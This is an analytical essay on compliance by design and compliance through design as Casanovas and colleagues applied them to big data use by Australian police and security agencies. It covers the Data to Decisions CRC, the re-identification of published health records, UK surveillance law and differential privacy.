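# Pompeu Casanovas on Regulatory Compliance by Design for Big Data and AI

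## What is compliance by design, and why did an Australian security research centre study it?

Compliance by design means building rules into a process or system before it runs, so that they are hard to break. The idea comes from business software. Between 2016 and 2019 Pompeu Casanovas, a legal scholar at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, worked with the law professor Louis de Koker and others to apply it to the use of big data by Australian police and security agencies. Big data here means very large, fast-growing and varied collections of data, and the methods analysts apply to them. The Data to Decisions Cooperative Research Centre (Data to Decisions CRC), a government-funded body that researched big data for law enforcement and national security, supported the work. The researchers wanted to know how agencies could use such data lawfully, and whether legal and privacy requirements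 could be built into the systems.

### Auditing a payment and blocking it

A clerk at a company could create a purchase order for a supplier that does not exist, approve it herself and send the money to her own account. Under compliance by design, the company changes its purchasing software so that no payment leaves until a second officer has approved the order. Compliance by detection instead relies on a person or a program to check for breaches during or after the process. For example, an auditor checking a sample of the year's payments may notice the fraud.

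The two-officer rule is a stock example in the field. Sadiq, Governatori and Namiri (2007), in *Modeling Control Objectives for Business Process Compliance*, divided it into an objective (prevent unauthorised use of the purchasing process), a risk (payments to suppliers that do not exist) and an internal control (two separate officers create and approve each order). They worked in business process management, the branch of computing that describes a firm's work as a chain of tasks and tries to improve it. Regulation had recently become a large part of that work. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put new duties on the boards of public companies and on accounting firms. Sadiq and her co-authors traced the separation of duties to section 404 of the Act. Namiri and Stojanovic proposed formal models of the same internal controls so that a program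 could reason about them.

Software firms were already selling compliance products, in a market that Sadiq and colleagues expected to pass $27 billion that year. Most of these products ran fixed checks against a company's records and produced an audit report. This was faster than paying consultants to read files, but it still detected breaches only after they had happened. The checks also accumulated, and each new law or amendment meant finding and rewriting the relevant ones. Sadiq and her colleagues thought no firm could keep this up. They proposed writing the requirements once, in a formal language, and then incorporating them into the models of the firm's processes.

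Casanovas, González-Conejero and de Koker (2017), in *Legal Compliance by Design (LCbD) and through Design (LCtD)*, count that earlier paper among the first in computer science to use the term "compliance by design". They also found the term in a 2004 civil engineering thesis on roundabouts, which slow drivers down without a police officer present. They use "legal compliance by design" when the rules are laws.

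### How a program checks a process against a rule

Guido Governatori, who co-wrote the 2007 paper, later joined the Australian project. In *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, Governatori (2014) explains the method through a checking program called Regorous. The modeller first draws the process as tasks joined by connectors. A connector may offer a choice between two branches or start two branches that must both finish. Every possible run from start to end is a "trace". If task A leads either to C, or to B followed by D and E in any order, the process has three traces: A-C, A-B-D-E and A-B-E-D.

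The modeller then attaches to each task a description of what is true once someone has done it. For a trace *t*, *State(t, n)* is the set of statements that hold after the *n*th task, and *Force(t, n)* is the set of obligations that apply at that point. The check compares the two sets, and the comparison depends on the kind of obligation. Governatori takes his examples from Australia's telecommunications consumer code of 2012:

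- A supplier has to acknowledge a telephone complaint immediately. The obligation applies at a single task, and the supplier breaches it if the acknowledgement is missing from *State(t, n)* at that task.
- For a complaint by email the supplier has two working days. The obligation applies over a run of tasks, and a breach occurs only if the acknowledgement is missing from every state in the run.
- While a complaint about a disputed sum is open and under investigation, the supplier may not start credit action over that sum. Here a single lapse anywhere in the run is a breach.

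Many laws and contracts attach a penalty or a remedy to a breach, and Governatori treats a process as compliant despite a breach if the remedy follows. Regorous goes through each trace task by task, adds the obligations that come into force, marks those that the process has met or breached, and looks for a remedy for each breach. The process passes if every trace passes, and is "weakly compliant" if only some do.

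The method has two weaknesses, and both matter much more for police than for purchasing departments. First, regulations are often vague, as Sadiq and colleagues conceded, so experts have to interpret them before anyone can write a formula. The program then checks the process against the experts' interpretation of the law. Second, a model of the process doesn't show who will actually carry out each step. *Why Do Banks Find Business Process Compliance So Challenging?* (2022), a study of Australian banking, lists separation of duties and deadlines among the requirements that nobody can verify at the design stage. A designer can put a second approval into every trace of the purchasing process, but whether two different people gave the two approvals can be checked only in the running system.

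Casanovas and colleagues repeat a claim from earlier work that one advantage of compliance by design is that it removes the need for later proof and correction. This seems too strong. They are more accurate in a footnote, where they write that the same system can use both design and detection, and that the usual advice is to use design when planning the process and detection while it runs.

### Privacy by design and a platform for European police

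Casanovas came to the subject from privacy and policing. According to the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, he took degrees in law and in philosophy and letters in 1981 and a doctorate in 1987, with a thesis on Michel Foucault. He later founded the university's Institute of Law and Technology. Much of his research is on the semantic web, the effort to publish data online in a form whose meaning computers can process, and on how lawyers might use it.

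Privacy by design means building privacy protection into a system from the start. *Open Source Intelligence, Open Social Intelligence and Privacy by Design* (Casanovas, 2014) traces the idea to fair information principles and to a proposal by the Microsoft architect Kim Cameron. The principles grew out of the legal tradition of Alan Westin, and they require organisations to collect little data, use it only for the stated purpose, be open about what they do with it and be accountable for it. Cameron proposed a layer of the web that would manage and secure users' identities. Ann Cavoukian, then privacy commissioner of Ontario, turned the idea of privacy by design into seven "foundational principles".

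The European Union wrote privacy by design into law through its data protection reform, which the Commission proposed in 2012 and the EU adopted in 2016. The reform also included a right to be forgotten and a right to move one's data between providers. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires "data protection by design and by default", and Article 20 of the companion directive on police and criminal justice does the same for law enforcement. Under the old rules for police, security was an exception that could suspend individual rights. The reform was meant to bring security within the same framework of fundamental rights, as Casanovas, Arraiza and colleagues (2014) point out in *Fighting Organized Crime Through Open Source Intelligence*.

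They had a practical reason to care because they worked on CAPER, an EU project that was building a platform for police forces to gather and share open-source intelligence. This is information from public sources such as websites, blogs and social networks. A crawler collected the material, and other modules analysed text in 13 languages, audio in 11, images and video. The platform also had face and speaker recognition. Such a tool is meant to pick up as much as it can about people and organisations, but privacy law restricts that kind of collection.

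The team's safeguards covered the users as well as the software. The team divided users into four roles and barred the system administrator from also acting as an analyst. The platform kept traceable logs and left analysts to judge whether someone was a suspect. The team borrowed "revocable privacy" from Bert-Jaap Koops and his Dutch colleagues, under which a system reveals personal data only after a set condition has been met. Either trusted third parties verify the condition or the system's architecture enforces it on its own, and CAPER combined the two approaches.

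Casanovas also tried to place each of the project's 23 data protection rules on a diagram of the platform's data flow. Nine would not fit because they governed what police officers did and had no counterpart in the processing of data. One required every force to carry out a privacy impact assessment. Another made a force's reasons for refusing someone access to their data subject to outside supervision. Koops and Ronald Leenes had already concluded that no one can hard-code privacy regulation and that designers should work on the attitudes of the people who run the systems. Casanovas accepted their analysis but thought there was still something to build if "design" covered institutions as well as code. His later notion of compliance through design starts from that broader meaning. Neither CAPER paper can show that the safeguards worked, since police were still testing the platform in 2014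 and the final ethical audit had not yet taken place.

### The Data to Decisions CRC

In August 2015, Casanovas presented the CAPER model in Australia at Deakin Law School's seminar *Regulatory Models for Open Source Intelligence (OSINT)* (2015). He joined Deakin University as a research fellow in March 2016 and moved to La Trobe University a year later, working for the Data to Decisions CRC at both. The editorial *Semantic Web for the Legal Domain* (2016), by Casanovas, Palmirani and colleagues, lists the centre's address at Deakin alongside his Barcelona address.

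The centre opened in 2014 under a federal scheme that pairs researchers with industry. Its purpose was to build data tools for the national security agencies and train people to use them. D2D CRC's *About us* lists a $25 million grant and a further $70 million from participants over five years. ACVT, the computer vision group that ran the centre's analytics program, put the total at "over $80M" at the time of the award. The Department of Home Affairs' *Grant Award View* (2018) records a later A$275,000 from the Australia-New Zealand Counter-Terrorism Committee for the final year.

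Law was a practical obstacle to that purpose. *Regulation of Big Data* (Casanovas, De Koker and colleagues, 2017) reports on interviews with officials and technologists that the centre's Law and Policy Program had commissioned. The Australians interviewed named legal and privacy issues more often than any other barrier to using big data. Sharing data between agencies made the problem worse. If software passes records from one agency to another automatically, no officer checks each transfer, and an audit will find an unlawful disclosure only after the receiving agency has read the file. Unlike a bad payment, which a company can often recover, the disclosure can't then be undone.

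De Koker, who had earlier studied how South African banks responded to customer identification rules, led the Law and Policy Program, first from Deakin and then from La Trobe. Casanovas led its Project C, whose full title referred to compliance by design and compliance through design "solutions to support automated information sharing". *Compliance by Design (CbD) and Compliance through Design (CtD)* (Casanovas and Hashmi 2019) lists the team. The lawyers included Danuta Mendelson, who held a research chair at Deakin, and David Watts, a former privacy commissioner for the state of Victoria. The computing researchers included Governatori, who led the legal informatics group at Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national research agency, and his colleague Mustafa Hashmi. Wolfgang Mayer and Markus Stumptner, computer scientists at the University of South Australia, worked on the centre's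 data systems, including an investigation platform for police.

The project's public record spans about three years. On 3 August 2016, de Koker, Mendelson, Casanovas and Watts spoke on Deakin Law School's panel *Regulation of Big Data in Australia*. They published their papers together in May 2017, arguing that law needs semantic and algorithmic tools alongside it to regulate big data. That December, at a workshop in Luxembourg, Casanovas, González-Conejero and de Koker presented a preliminary survey of compliance by design, for which they had reviewed 280 publications. Hashmi, Casanovas and de Koker presented the first results of a fuller literature survey at the next workshop, in 2018.

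The team's reports for the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission, the national criminal intelligence agency, date from 2019. Casanovas and Hashmi's report, dated 28 March, sorts the sources of legal rules and sets up a scheme for classifying the compliance literature. They still called the scheme "work in progress" in the final version of 24 June. The team also reported on spent convictions, which are old and usually minor convictions that a person no longer has to disclose.

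The centre closed six days after that final version. Its chief executive, Mazumdar (2019), wrote in a farewell titled *D2D CRC #jobdone* that it was winding up "as planned" at the end of its five years, and that two spinout companies, Fivecast and NQRY, would carry on much of its technology. Its chairman, Scully (2019), wrote in his own farewell, *The end is never the end. The D2D legacy lives on*, that the technical programs had produced tools that businesses already had, and that the Law and Policy Program had "recommended solutions".

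## Why did the 2017 paper hold that law alone cannot regulate big data?

In *Regulation of Big Data*, Casanovas and colleagues argue that constitutions, statutes and court rulings cannot regulate big data by themselves. They want to supplement the law with semantic tools, which attach rules to data in a form that software can read, and algorithmic tools, which use mathematics to limit what anyone can learn about a person from the data. The paper grew out of the Deakin panel of August 2016, and its four topics are still only loosely connected: interviews with officials, technical fixes for privacy, British surveillance law and the semantic web. The main argument links the last two. Casanovas and colleagues find that even the surveillance statute they rate most highly leaves out the algorithms that process the data, and they conclude that legal protections must also be built into the data and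 the software.

### What the interviews can show

Janet Chan and Lyria Bennett Moses, of the UNSW law school in Sydney, led the interview study. Between March 2015 and March 2016, the researchers interviewed 63 people: 38 in Australia, 14 in the UK and 11 in Canada. Of 37 Australians, 13 named legal and privacy issues as a barrier to using big data, 11 named public trust and 9 named difficulty getting data held by other agencies. When discussing risks, 12 of 38 named privacy, 10 named misuse of data and 10 named misplaced trust in technology. British interviewees worried more about old systems and short staffing. Nine of the 14 raised technical or resource problems, compared with 8 of 37 Australians.

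These numbers are small. Law and public trust top the Australian list with a difference of only two people, and nearly two thirds of the Australians did not name law as a barrier. Chan and Bennett Moses (2016), in *Making Sense of Big Data for Security*, call their Australian results "indicative rather than representative" because they did not choose the interviewees at random. Government agencies and the centre's partners helped find them. Most interviewees from operational agencies were managers or above, and more than half of the security staff interviewed said they were not using big data.

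A sample like this is useful for learning what people worry about and where they disagree. Technologists, for example, hoped that big data would let police anticipate crime, while operational staff mostly wanted help with their current cases. One technologist recalled that for years clients' most requested feature was some version of a "find terrorist" button. But the interviews can't show how common any view is in a police force, and they give little support to the paper's thesis. An official who sees the law as an obstacle may want fewer rules, clearer rules or better software, and we can't tell which from the counts.

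Almost all the interview participants also wanted data that identified people, which matters for the paper's technical proposals. "It's no value if it's de-identified," one operational interviewee told Chan and Bennett Moses.

### Doubts about technical fixes

De-identification means removing or altering details so that nobody can tell whom a record describes. Privacy law covers only personal information, so it no longer applies to a dataset once an agency has de-identified it. Ann Cavoukian, the commissioner who developed the privacy by design principles, and Daniel Castro of a Washington technology think tank defend the practice. They accept that no method works every time but think careful risk assessment gives enough protection. Arvind Narayanan and Edward Felten of Princeton reply that nobody has shown de-identification to work, and that the risk estimates assume an attacker who knows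 unrealistically little. Casanovas and colleagues do not take a side. They think de-identification may be acceptable in some cases but admit they can't say which.

They are also wary of distributed ledgers, the technology behind Bitcoin. A distributed ledger is a shared record with copies in many places, and members can add an entry only when they agree that it is valid. A company that controls most of the members therefore controls the record. An entry that records someone's bankruptcy or change of gender may be permanent. Privacy law also assumes that some organisation collected the data and must answer for them, but a ledger run by its members may have no such organisation.

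Consent tools attach permissions to personal data and let software negotiate its use on a person's behalf. The authors think these tools are worth exploring, but note that the underlying technology gained a bad reputation when the entertainment industry used it to control copying. They doubt that the related American idea of treating personal data as the person's own property will be widely accepted outside the United States.

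### The health records and the census

The paper's main Australian example of de-identification failed within six weeks. On 1 August 2016 the Department of Health published the medical and pharmaceutical billing records of a tenth of Australians, some going back to 1984. It had encrypted the identity numbers, shifted each patient's dates by up to two weeks and removed rare items, and it promised that nobody could re-identify patients or providers. Casanovas and colleagues found it puzzling that the announcement gave no details of the method. On 8 September three computer scientists at the University of Melbourne told the government that they could decrypt the providers' numbers, and the department withdrew the data the same day. The journal received the paper on 25 September, but the authors mention only that the data were unavailable, in a note in their reference list.

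The same three scientists later identified patients without decrypting anything. In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) searched for records that matched facts from news stories and Wikipedia pages, such as the birth dates of a public figure's children or a footballer's operations. Seven of their 43 searches returned exactly one record. Since the data covered only one Australian in ten, most of the people they searched for were probably not in it, and a few of the matches may have been coincidences. Teague also searched for herself. The data included 17,310 women born in her year, of whom 59 had given birth in the same two years as she had. None of the 59 had given birth on the same dates, so she was not in the sample, but if she had been, a few ordinary facts would have been enough to find her.

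Blurring the dates further would not have helped much. With dates shifted by up to 14 days, more than 55,000 women had a pattern of childbirth that nobody else in the data shared. At 28 days the figure was about 30,000. At 90 days more than 9,000 women were still unique, and by then the dates would have been too inaccurate for many medical studies.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, closed its investigation in March 2018. OAIC's *MBS/PBS data publication* (2018) reports about 1,500 downloads. The commissioner found that the department had breached the Privacy Act by disclosing providers' information and by taking inadequate steps to protect the dataset as a whole. He did not find that it had disclosed patients' personal information, because he did not consider the patients "reasonably identifiable". *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get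 Off* (2019), by the Melbourne team, contrasts that finding with the team's own confident re-identification of several patients. By then the team had also re-identified people in a second government dataset, from the state of Victoria.

So the doubts about de-identification were justified, at least for long and detailed records that anyone can download. The regulator himself was unsure whether such data could ever be both safe to publish and useful. The case is weaker evidence that law is not enough, because the remedies the commissioner pointed to were ordinary administrative ones. He criticised the lack of a documented approval process and proper risk management, and thought that guidance the government issued that December would probably have prevented the release. Culnane and colleagues recommended a mathematical technique for data that agencies publish, and secure, controlled access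 for researchers who need the sensitive records.

The paper's other Australian example, that the online platform "was hacked" on the day of the 2016 census, needs correcting. Alastair MacGibbon, the prime minister's adviser on cyber security, who led the official review, told a Senate inquiry that the site was "neither hacked nor was it shut down by malicious actors", according to Computerworld's *How 2016 Census failure unfolded*. The inquiry's account is in Parliament of Australia's *The conduct of the 2016 census*. Four times on 9 August, unknown attackers flooded the site with requests, which blocks access but takes no data. The fourth attack was small, but it got past a filter on foreign traffic. IBM, the contractor, restarted its routers, and one came back without its settings. Meanwhile, a faulty monitor seemed to show data leaving the system. The Australian Bureau of Statistics kept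 the site closed as a precaution until 11 August, but nobody had taken any data.

The review was finished by 13 October 2016, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *2016 Census Overview*, and the government tabled it in November. The journal accepted the paper the following April, so the authors had time to correct the error. They also write that the failure had shattered trust in the bureau, "perhaps irreparably". The Australian Treasury's *Statement on the MacGibbon Review* (2016) reports that more than 96 per cent of households completed the census, about the same as in 2011. Because the census is compulsory, this is a better measure of obedience than of trust, and MacGibbon did expect lasting damage to confidence in online government services. The privacy issue was the bureau's decision to keep names and addresses for much longer than before, which had caused public concern.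 The outage came from poor preparation by the bureau and its contractor.

### The double lock

The paper's legal case rests on the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which brought the surveillance powers of police and intelligence agencies into one statute. Some of these powers are "bulk" powers. They let an intelligence service collect or keep data on large numbers of people, most of whom it has no reason to suspect. Casanovas and colleagues consider the Act more advanced than the equivalent Australian and Canadian laws, chiefly because of its "double lock", under which a minister and then a judge must agree to a warrant:

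1. The agency applies to the Secretary of State with evidence that the warrant is necessary and proportionate.
2. The minister decides personally whether the warrant is necessary on a ground listed in the Act. For targeted interception the grounds are national security, serious crime, and economic well-being where it bears on national security.
3. The minister also decides whether the intrusion is proportionate to what the agency hopes to achieve. This includes asking whether a less intrusive method would do and how sensitive the information is.
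4. A Judicial Commissioner, who must hold or have held high judicial office, reviews the minister's conclusions. If the commissioner refuses, he or she must give written reasons, and the minister may then ask the head of the oversight body, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to decide.

The paper's account of the fourth step is slightly inaccurate. It says that the judge applies the same test of necessity as the minister and follows the principles of judicial review only on proportionality, but the section quoted in its footnote applies those principles to both necessity and proportionality. This makes the second lock weaker than the paper suggests, because a court on judicial review generally asks whether a decision was lawful and reasonable, and does not make the decision again.

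They object that the Act "does not directly regulate the nature and use of automated algorithms" that link, filter and draw inferences from bulk data. Suppose an intelligence service has a warrant to keep a country's travel records. Its analysts might look up a few named suspects, or they might run a program that scores every passenger for likeness to past suspects. The second use is far more intrusive, although the data are the same. The objection is fair, and later work on the UK agencies supports it. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), writing for a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a framework for judging the extra intrusion that automated analysis may cause after an agency has lawfully collected the data. The Act can still regulate these algorithms indirectly, because the minister and the judge must consider whether the conduct under the warrant is proportionate,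 and they can ask how the agency means to search the records.

Parliament has since loosened the double lock for some data. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 created a separate procedure, in force since October 2024, for bulk datasets in which people have "no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". The head of an intelligence service, or an official acting for the head, can now authorise the service to keep and examine such a dataset. No minister has to approve the individual decision. A judge normally has to approve it, but reviews only whether the dataset qualifies as low-privacy, and leaves necessity and proportionality to the service. If a judge has already approved the dataset's category, the service can go ahead without further approval from a judge. In urgent cases, a judge reviews the decision afterwards, within three working days.

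The factors for deciding what counts as low privacy include the nature of the data, whether people made them public themselves and how widely they are known. None of the listed factors covers what a program could infer by combining the dataset with others. In its *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice*, Privacy International complains that the draft codes under the new Act leave the whole regime ambiguous and open to arbitrary use.

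The oversight body, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), has issued guidance on algorithms. The 2016 Act gave it a panel of technical advisers, which in April 2025 published a set of questions for judging whether an AI model is proportionate. IPCO's *AI Assessment Framework* covers a model's development, its operation and the use of its results, and states that there are "no correct or incorrect answers". The panel's advice cannot bind the judges, and IPCO (2025) says that the framework does not replace the Act's own test of proportionality. The 2017 paper's objection to the statute therefore still holds, but the help that has arrived since then is expert advice to the people who make the decisions, rather than a new rule or code.

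### The meta-rule of law

Casanovas calls his answer to this gap the meta-rule of law. In the paper, law means the binding rules that parliaments and courts lay down, and the rule of law protects citizens by restricting the arbitrary use of power. The meta-rule of law is the same protection written into formal systems, in the languages of the web. Casanovas and colleagues think it is necessary because laws are national and written in ordinary language, whereas data cross borders and programs can act only on formal instructions.

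The paper's main semantic tool is the machine-readable licence. A Creative Commons licence, which lets authors share their work on set terms, exists in three versions: a legal text, a plain summary and a version for software. The Open Digital Rights Language, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, lets publishers attach metadata to data, setting out who may do what with it. On the paper's reading of the standard, anything without explicit permission is forbidden. In one example, a person finds their family tree, children included, on a commercial website that has combined 1.5 billion profiles. At present that person has to find the site and go through a slow process to opt out. If the data carried a licence, the site's software would need permission first. However, an earlier survey had found that nearly 40 per cent of linked databases had no licence.

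The most important of the algorithmic tools is differential privacy, the technique that Culnane and her colleagues would later recommend for published data. It adds random noise to the answers that a database gives, so that the answers hardly depend on any one person's record. Let *D* and *D′* be two databases that differ only in one person's data, and let *M* be the program that answers questions. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible answers *S*,

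Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

A small ε means strong protection. If ε is 0.1, including a person's record can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 11 per cent. Suppose a researcher asks how many patients in a town take a certain drug. One patient changes the true count by at most one, so noise of around ten either way is enough to hide them, and for a large town the answer is still useful. Each further question weakens the protection, because its ε adds to the total. After 50 questions at 0.1 the total is 5, and including the person's record can make a set of answers up to about 148 times as likely, compared with about 1.1 times for a single question. Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth, whose textbook the paper quotes, warn that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy". In the version that Apple was introducing in 2016, the phone adds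 the noise itself, so the company never receives the raw data.

Neither differential privacy nor licensing fits police work well. Differential privacy lets people study a population while learning almost nothing about any individual in it, but the investigators in the interview study wanted to learn about individuals. Casanovas and colleagues partly recognise this difficulty when they say that the technique was designed for a slightly different situation. A licence that depends on a person's permission is no better suited to a secret investigation, because the police will not ask a suspect for consent. Licences could still be useful between agencies, where a record might carry a label showing the receiving system that it came from a warrant and that officers may use it in only one case.

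### From a gap in the law to a job for software

The 2017 paper shows that one statute does not directly regulate algorithms, but it doesn't follow that no statute can. Parliament could require agencies to test their programs for error, keep records of how they use them, and submit both the programs and the records to inspection. The paper itself describes a law with some of this reach, the EU's data protection regulation, which backs its principles with heavy fines.

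The point about borders is a better argument for code. A label can travel with a record into another country's system, where the first country's police have no authority. But the authors acknowledge that web standards are not mandatory, so a law or an agreement would still have to make the receiving agency obey the label. Software also can't weigh a threat to the public against the privacy of a million travellers, which is the judgement at the centre of the double lock. It can enforce the terms of a warrant after a minister and a judge have settled them.

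Casanovas and colleagues want tools that complement the law, and they call the legal function of the new standards "still uncertain". This modest thesis is reasonable, particularly for automated systems that move more records than any officer could check. However, the paper does not test it. It describes no system in which a licence or a privacy algorithm kept an agency within the law, so its warning about unproven technical fixes also applies to its own proposals.

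### Eight draft principles

In October 2017 the Data to Decisions CRC's Law and Policy Program drafted a set of principles for the use of big data by Australian police and security agencies. Mayer, Casanovas and colleagues, in *Semantic Workflows in Law Enforcement Investigations and Legal Requirements*, list all eight. In brief:

1. Agencies should analyse personal information only when this is justified and reasonably necessary for a defined and legitimate purpose.
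2. Every stage in the handling of information, including the analysis, must be proportionate.
3. The rules should be clear and consistent.
4. Agencies should support the integrity of data and analysis.
5. They must protect data and systems.
6. Agencies and individual officers must be accountable.
7. Agencies should review rules and systems regularly, and at other times when there is reason to.
8. The rules should support openness while protecting operational secrecy where that is necessary and justified.

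The second principle fills a gap that Mayer and colleagues found in the British Act, since it applies proportionality to the analysis of data as well as its collection. But they admit that principles "do not provide any mechanism to easily implement or embed them". People can use principles to settle a dispute after it has arisen, and a project team might turn them into more specific rules and then into a formal language, though Mayer and colleagues warn against underestimating how hard that would be. In Australia the scope of privacy, procedural fairness and the tests of proportionality was unsettled, so a programmer trying to encode the second principle would have had no fixed rule to work from.

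## What does compliance through design add to compliance by design?

A program that checks for compliance can only apply the law as experts have interpreted it. In their 2017 survey, Casanovas and colleagues argue that interpreting the law should count as part of the design. They propose a wider notion, compliance through design, which adds legal interpretation, institutions, roles and ethics to the coded rules.

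### Two banks and one statute

To build a model of the rules, experts extract them from several sources. Casanovas and colleagues call this extraction "a policy-driven set of tasks", because the experts must make choices that the law leaves open.

Their example comes from banking. National laws generally require a bank to identify its customers. The bank collects each person's name and other details and, depending on the risk, checks them against official documents or other reliable data. Suppose the statute is 20 years old and does not mention mobile phones. The managers of one bank follow the spirit of the law and require a mobile number because they believe parliament would ask for one today. The managers of another bank read the statute literally and don't ask for the number, since collecting and storing data costs money. Even if programmers at both banks then wrote faultless software,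 and each system passed a check against its own model, the two systems would treat the same customer differently.

Managers also have motives that have little to do with interpretation. De Koker's research on South African banks found that some collected more data than the law required because they feared identity fraud or wanted to profile customers for marketing. A bank may also want more data but have computers too old to store it.

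The choice matters most to poor customers. Someone without a phone can't open an account at the first bank, although the statute would allow it. If the government has a policy of bringing poor people into the banking system, the managers may or may not consider it when they set the rule. Once the programmers have made the phone number a required field, nobody looking at the screen can tell that the managers had a choice. Casanovas and colleagues want designers to make such decisions and the reasons for them explicit.

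The example shows that two systems can comply by design and still carry out different policies, but it is less clear that the remedy needed a new name. The closest precedent in the survey is Christiaanse and Hulstijn's study of automated controls on how the region around Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, bought taxi services for elderly and disabled people. Software could collect the data, monitor the contracts and send warnings, but an auditor still had to judge whether the controls were suitable and whether they worked. Christiaanse and Hulstijn called this compliance by design "in a broader sense", and Casanovas and colleagues say it is quite close to what they mean by compliance through design.

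### Four features and a shifting definition

In another paper of 2017, Mayer and colleagues explained why they thought police work in particular needed the wider notion. Compliance with the law depends on conditions that change and that nobody can completely foresee, so a designer can't model the whole of it in advance as a process. They give compliance through design four features:

- It is context-dependent. An officer may be free to use a record in one investigation and barred from using it in another.
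- It is interactive, with people and software each doing part of the work.
- It is interpretive, because experts have to decide what the law means before anyone writes code.
- It is complex, because the rules come from many sources and experts must first identify them.

Mayer and colleagues hardly explain the list, but they are clearer about the organisation needed around the software. Compliance through design requires "roles, functions and responsibilities for the key roleplayers", and institutions with internal and external controls. For a database that several police forces share, this would mean keeping the coded rules but making the organisation accountable for them, by naming the people who interpret the law, those who approve changes to the rules and the outsiders who inspect the result.

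The definitions are inconsistent, however. The survey says that compliance through design "should be differentiated" from compliance by design, but also that it includes compliance by design, along with community-building and institutions. Mayer and colleagues call compliance through design "a CbD approach", which makes it a kind of compliance by design, but contrast the two a few lines later. In between, they say that compliance by design brings ethics and policies into an institutional model, which elsewhere is what distinguishes compliance through design. A year later, some of the same researchers described the two as an "overlapping conceptual continuum".

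The most workable reading is that compliance by design is the coded part of a larger arrangement, but the loose boundary makes the idea hard to test. Designers can explain a system's success or failure afterwards by saying that it had or lacked the right institutions. A fair test would need a list, drawn up beforehand, of the roles and controls a system must have to qualify.

### The legal quadrant

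Casanovas tried to bring order to the wider set of rules with a scheme that he calls the legal quadrant. It sorts rules by their source and gives each source its own degree of compliance. Applied to the bank, it would look like this:

| Source of rules | Degree of compliance | In the bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard law: binding rules that courts can enforce | Abidance | The statute on identifying customers |
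| Policies: plans that an organisation or government has officially adopted | Conformance | The managers' decision to require a mobile number |
| Soft law: standards, principles and best practices that do not bind | Accordance | International standards against money laundering |
| Ethics: values and the professional codes based on them | Congruence | Fairness to customers who have no phone |

One dimension of the quadrant is institutional power, which can back a rule with anything from a mild incentive to criminal punishment. The other is social dialogue, the negotiation and agreement through which people come to accept a rule. Casanovas and Hashmi warn that the categories blur, and that a company's policy may bind people more tightly in practice than some statutes do. The bank clerk is an example, since the statute lets her open an account for a customer without a phone, but the form on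 her screen requires a phone number.

The quadrant is useful as a reminder of where to look for rules. A team that modelled only the statute would miss the international standards and the government's policy on access to banking. But the quadrant doesn't provide a way to decide what to do when the sources conflict, and it names four degrees without giving a scale to measure them. In 2019 Casanovas and Hashmi wrote that they were "looking for some value to be assigned" to norms according to how strongly they bind and how far people accept them. Casanovas used the same sentence in a book chapter five years later.

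### What the 2018 survey measured

In *Legal Compliance Through Design* (2018), Hashmi, Casanovas and de Koker searched the earlier literature for a gap that compliance through design could fill. They collected 324 articles on compliance, discarded 35 after checking their quality and relevance, and analysed the remaining 289. Separately, they grouped 365 legal concepts into eight sets based on the quadrant. They turned 40 of the most common terms into 126 codes and used software to mark where each code occurred in the articles.

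Their main result concerns hard law. Of 106 coded concepts, 52 per cent had a similarity index of zero, "which means these concepts have not been discussed in the analysed literature". They conclude that technical writers on compliance focus on business processes and rarely mention constitutional principles such as proportionality.

The index can't support that conclusion. It is the Jaccard coefficient, which measures how far two terms occur in the same places. Let *M*₁₁ be the number of articles that contain both terms, *M*₁₀ the number that contain only the first and *M*₀₁ the number that contain only the second. The standard formula is

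*J* = *M*₁₁ / (*M*₀₁ + *M*₁₀ + *M*₁₁).

Suppose that 20 articles discuss proportionality and 20 different articles discuss sanctions. No article contains both terms, so *J* is zero, although 40 articles discuss one or the other. A term that is missing from every article also gives zero, so the index alone can't distinguish the two cases. Since the index always compares a pair of terms, it is also unclear how a single concept could have its own score.

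Hashmi and colleagues print the formula with *M*₁₀ on top instead of *M*₁₁. In the example, this would give 0.5 for two terms that never appear together, while two terms that always appeared together would score zero. This is probably a misprint, because they treat high values as a sign of closeness. They also report a Jaccard score of 0.571 and a correlation of 1 for "judicial systems" and "case law". If both figures described whether the terms were present in the same articles, a correlation of 1 would mean that the terms always occurred together, and the Jaccard score would also be 1. The two figures must therefore be based on different kinds of data, and the paper does not explain which.

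Counting the articles that mention each term would have answered the question better, but the result would still depend on the choice of articles. The 2018 paper names general or technical databases, such as Google Scholar and IEEE Xplore, while the 2019 report adds legal databases such as Westlaw and AustLII. Articles from technical databases would probably contain little about constitutional law. A missing term is also not always a fault. Hashmi and colleagues regret that the literature leaves virtue ethics aside, but a paper on checking purchase orders has no obvious reason to discuss it.

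Their general impression may still be right. The 2017 survey cites a review by Akhigbe, Amyot and Richards, who found that only 4 per cent of the studies they examined dealt with putting compliance into effect, and 16 per cent with analysing it. This is a different gap, between modelling rules and using them, and it matters at least as much to anyone who wants to build a working system.

### The objections to regulating by design

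Other scholars have criticised the whole practice of using design to control behaviour. Prifti, Morley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 174 articles on it in *Regulation by design*. They use "compliance by design" more narrowly than Casanovas, to mean systems that make their users obey a rule, and they criticise these systems most harshly.

One complaint is that rules enforced by design are rigid. A speed bump slows both a reckless driver and an ambulance, whereas a police officer would wave the ambulance through. People can disobey most laws and face the consequences, but *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on AI in the public sector, points out that design can make disobedience impossible. If a rule is then applied to someone by mistake, that person cannot break it and defend the decision afterwards.

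Supporters of compliance through design can reasonably reply that it is only partly automated, and that Mayer and colleagues want systems that can represent competing interpretations of the same law. A bank that followed their advice would let the clerk send a customer without a phone to someone with the authority to decide. The related complaint that such systems reduce people's autonomy is weaker when the users are police officers, because privacy law exists partly to limit what officers may choose to do with other people's data.

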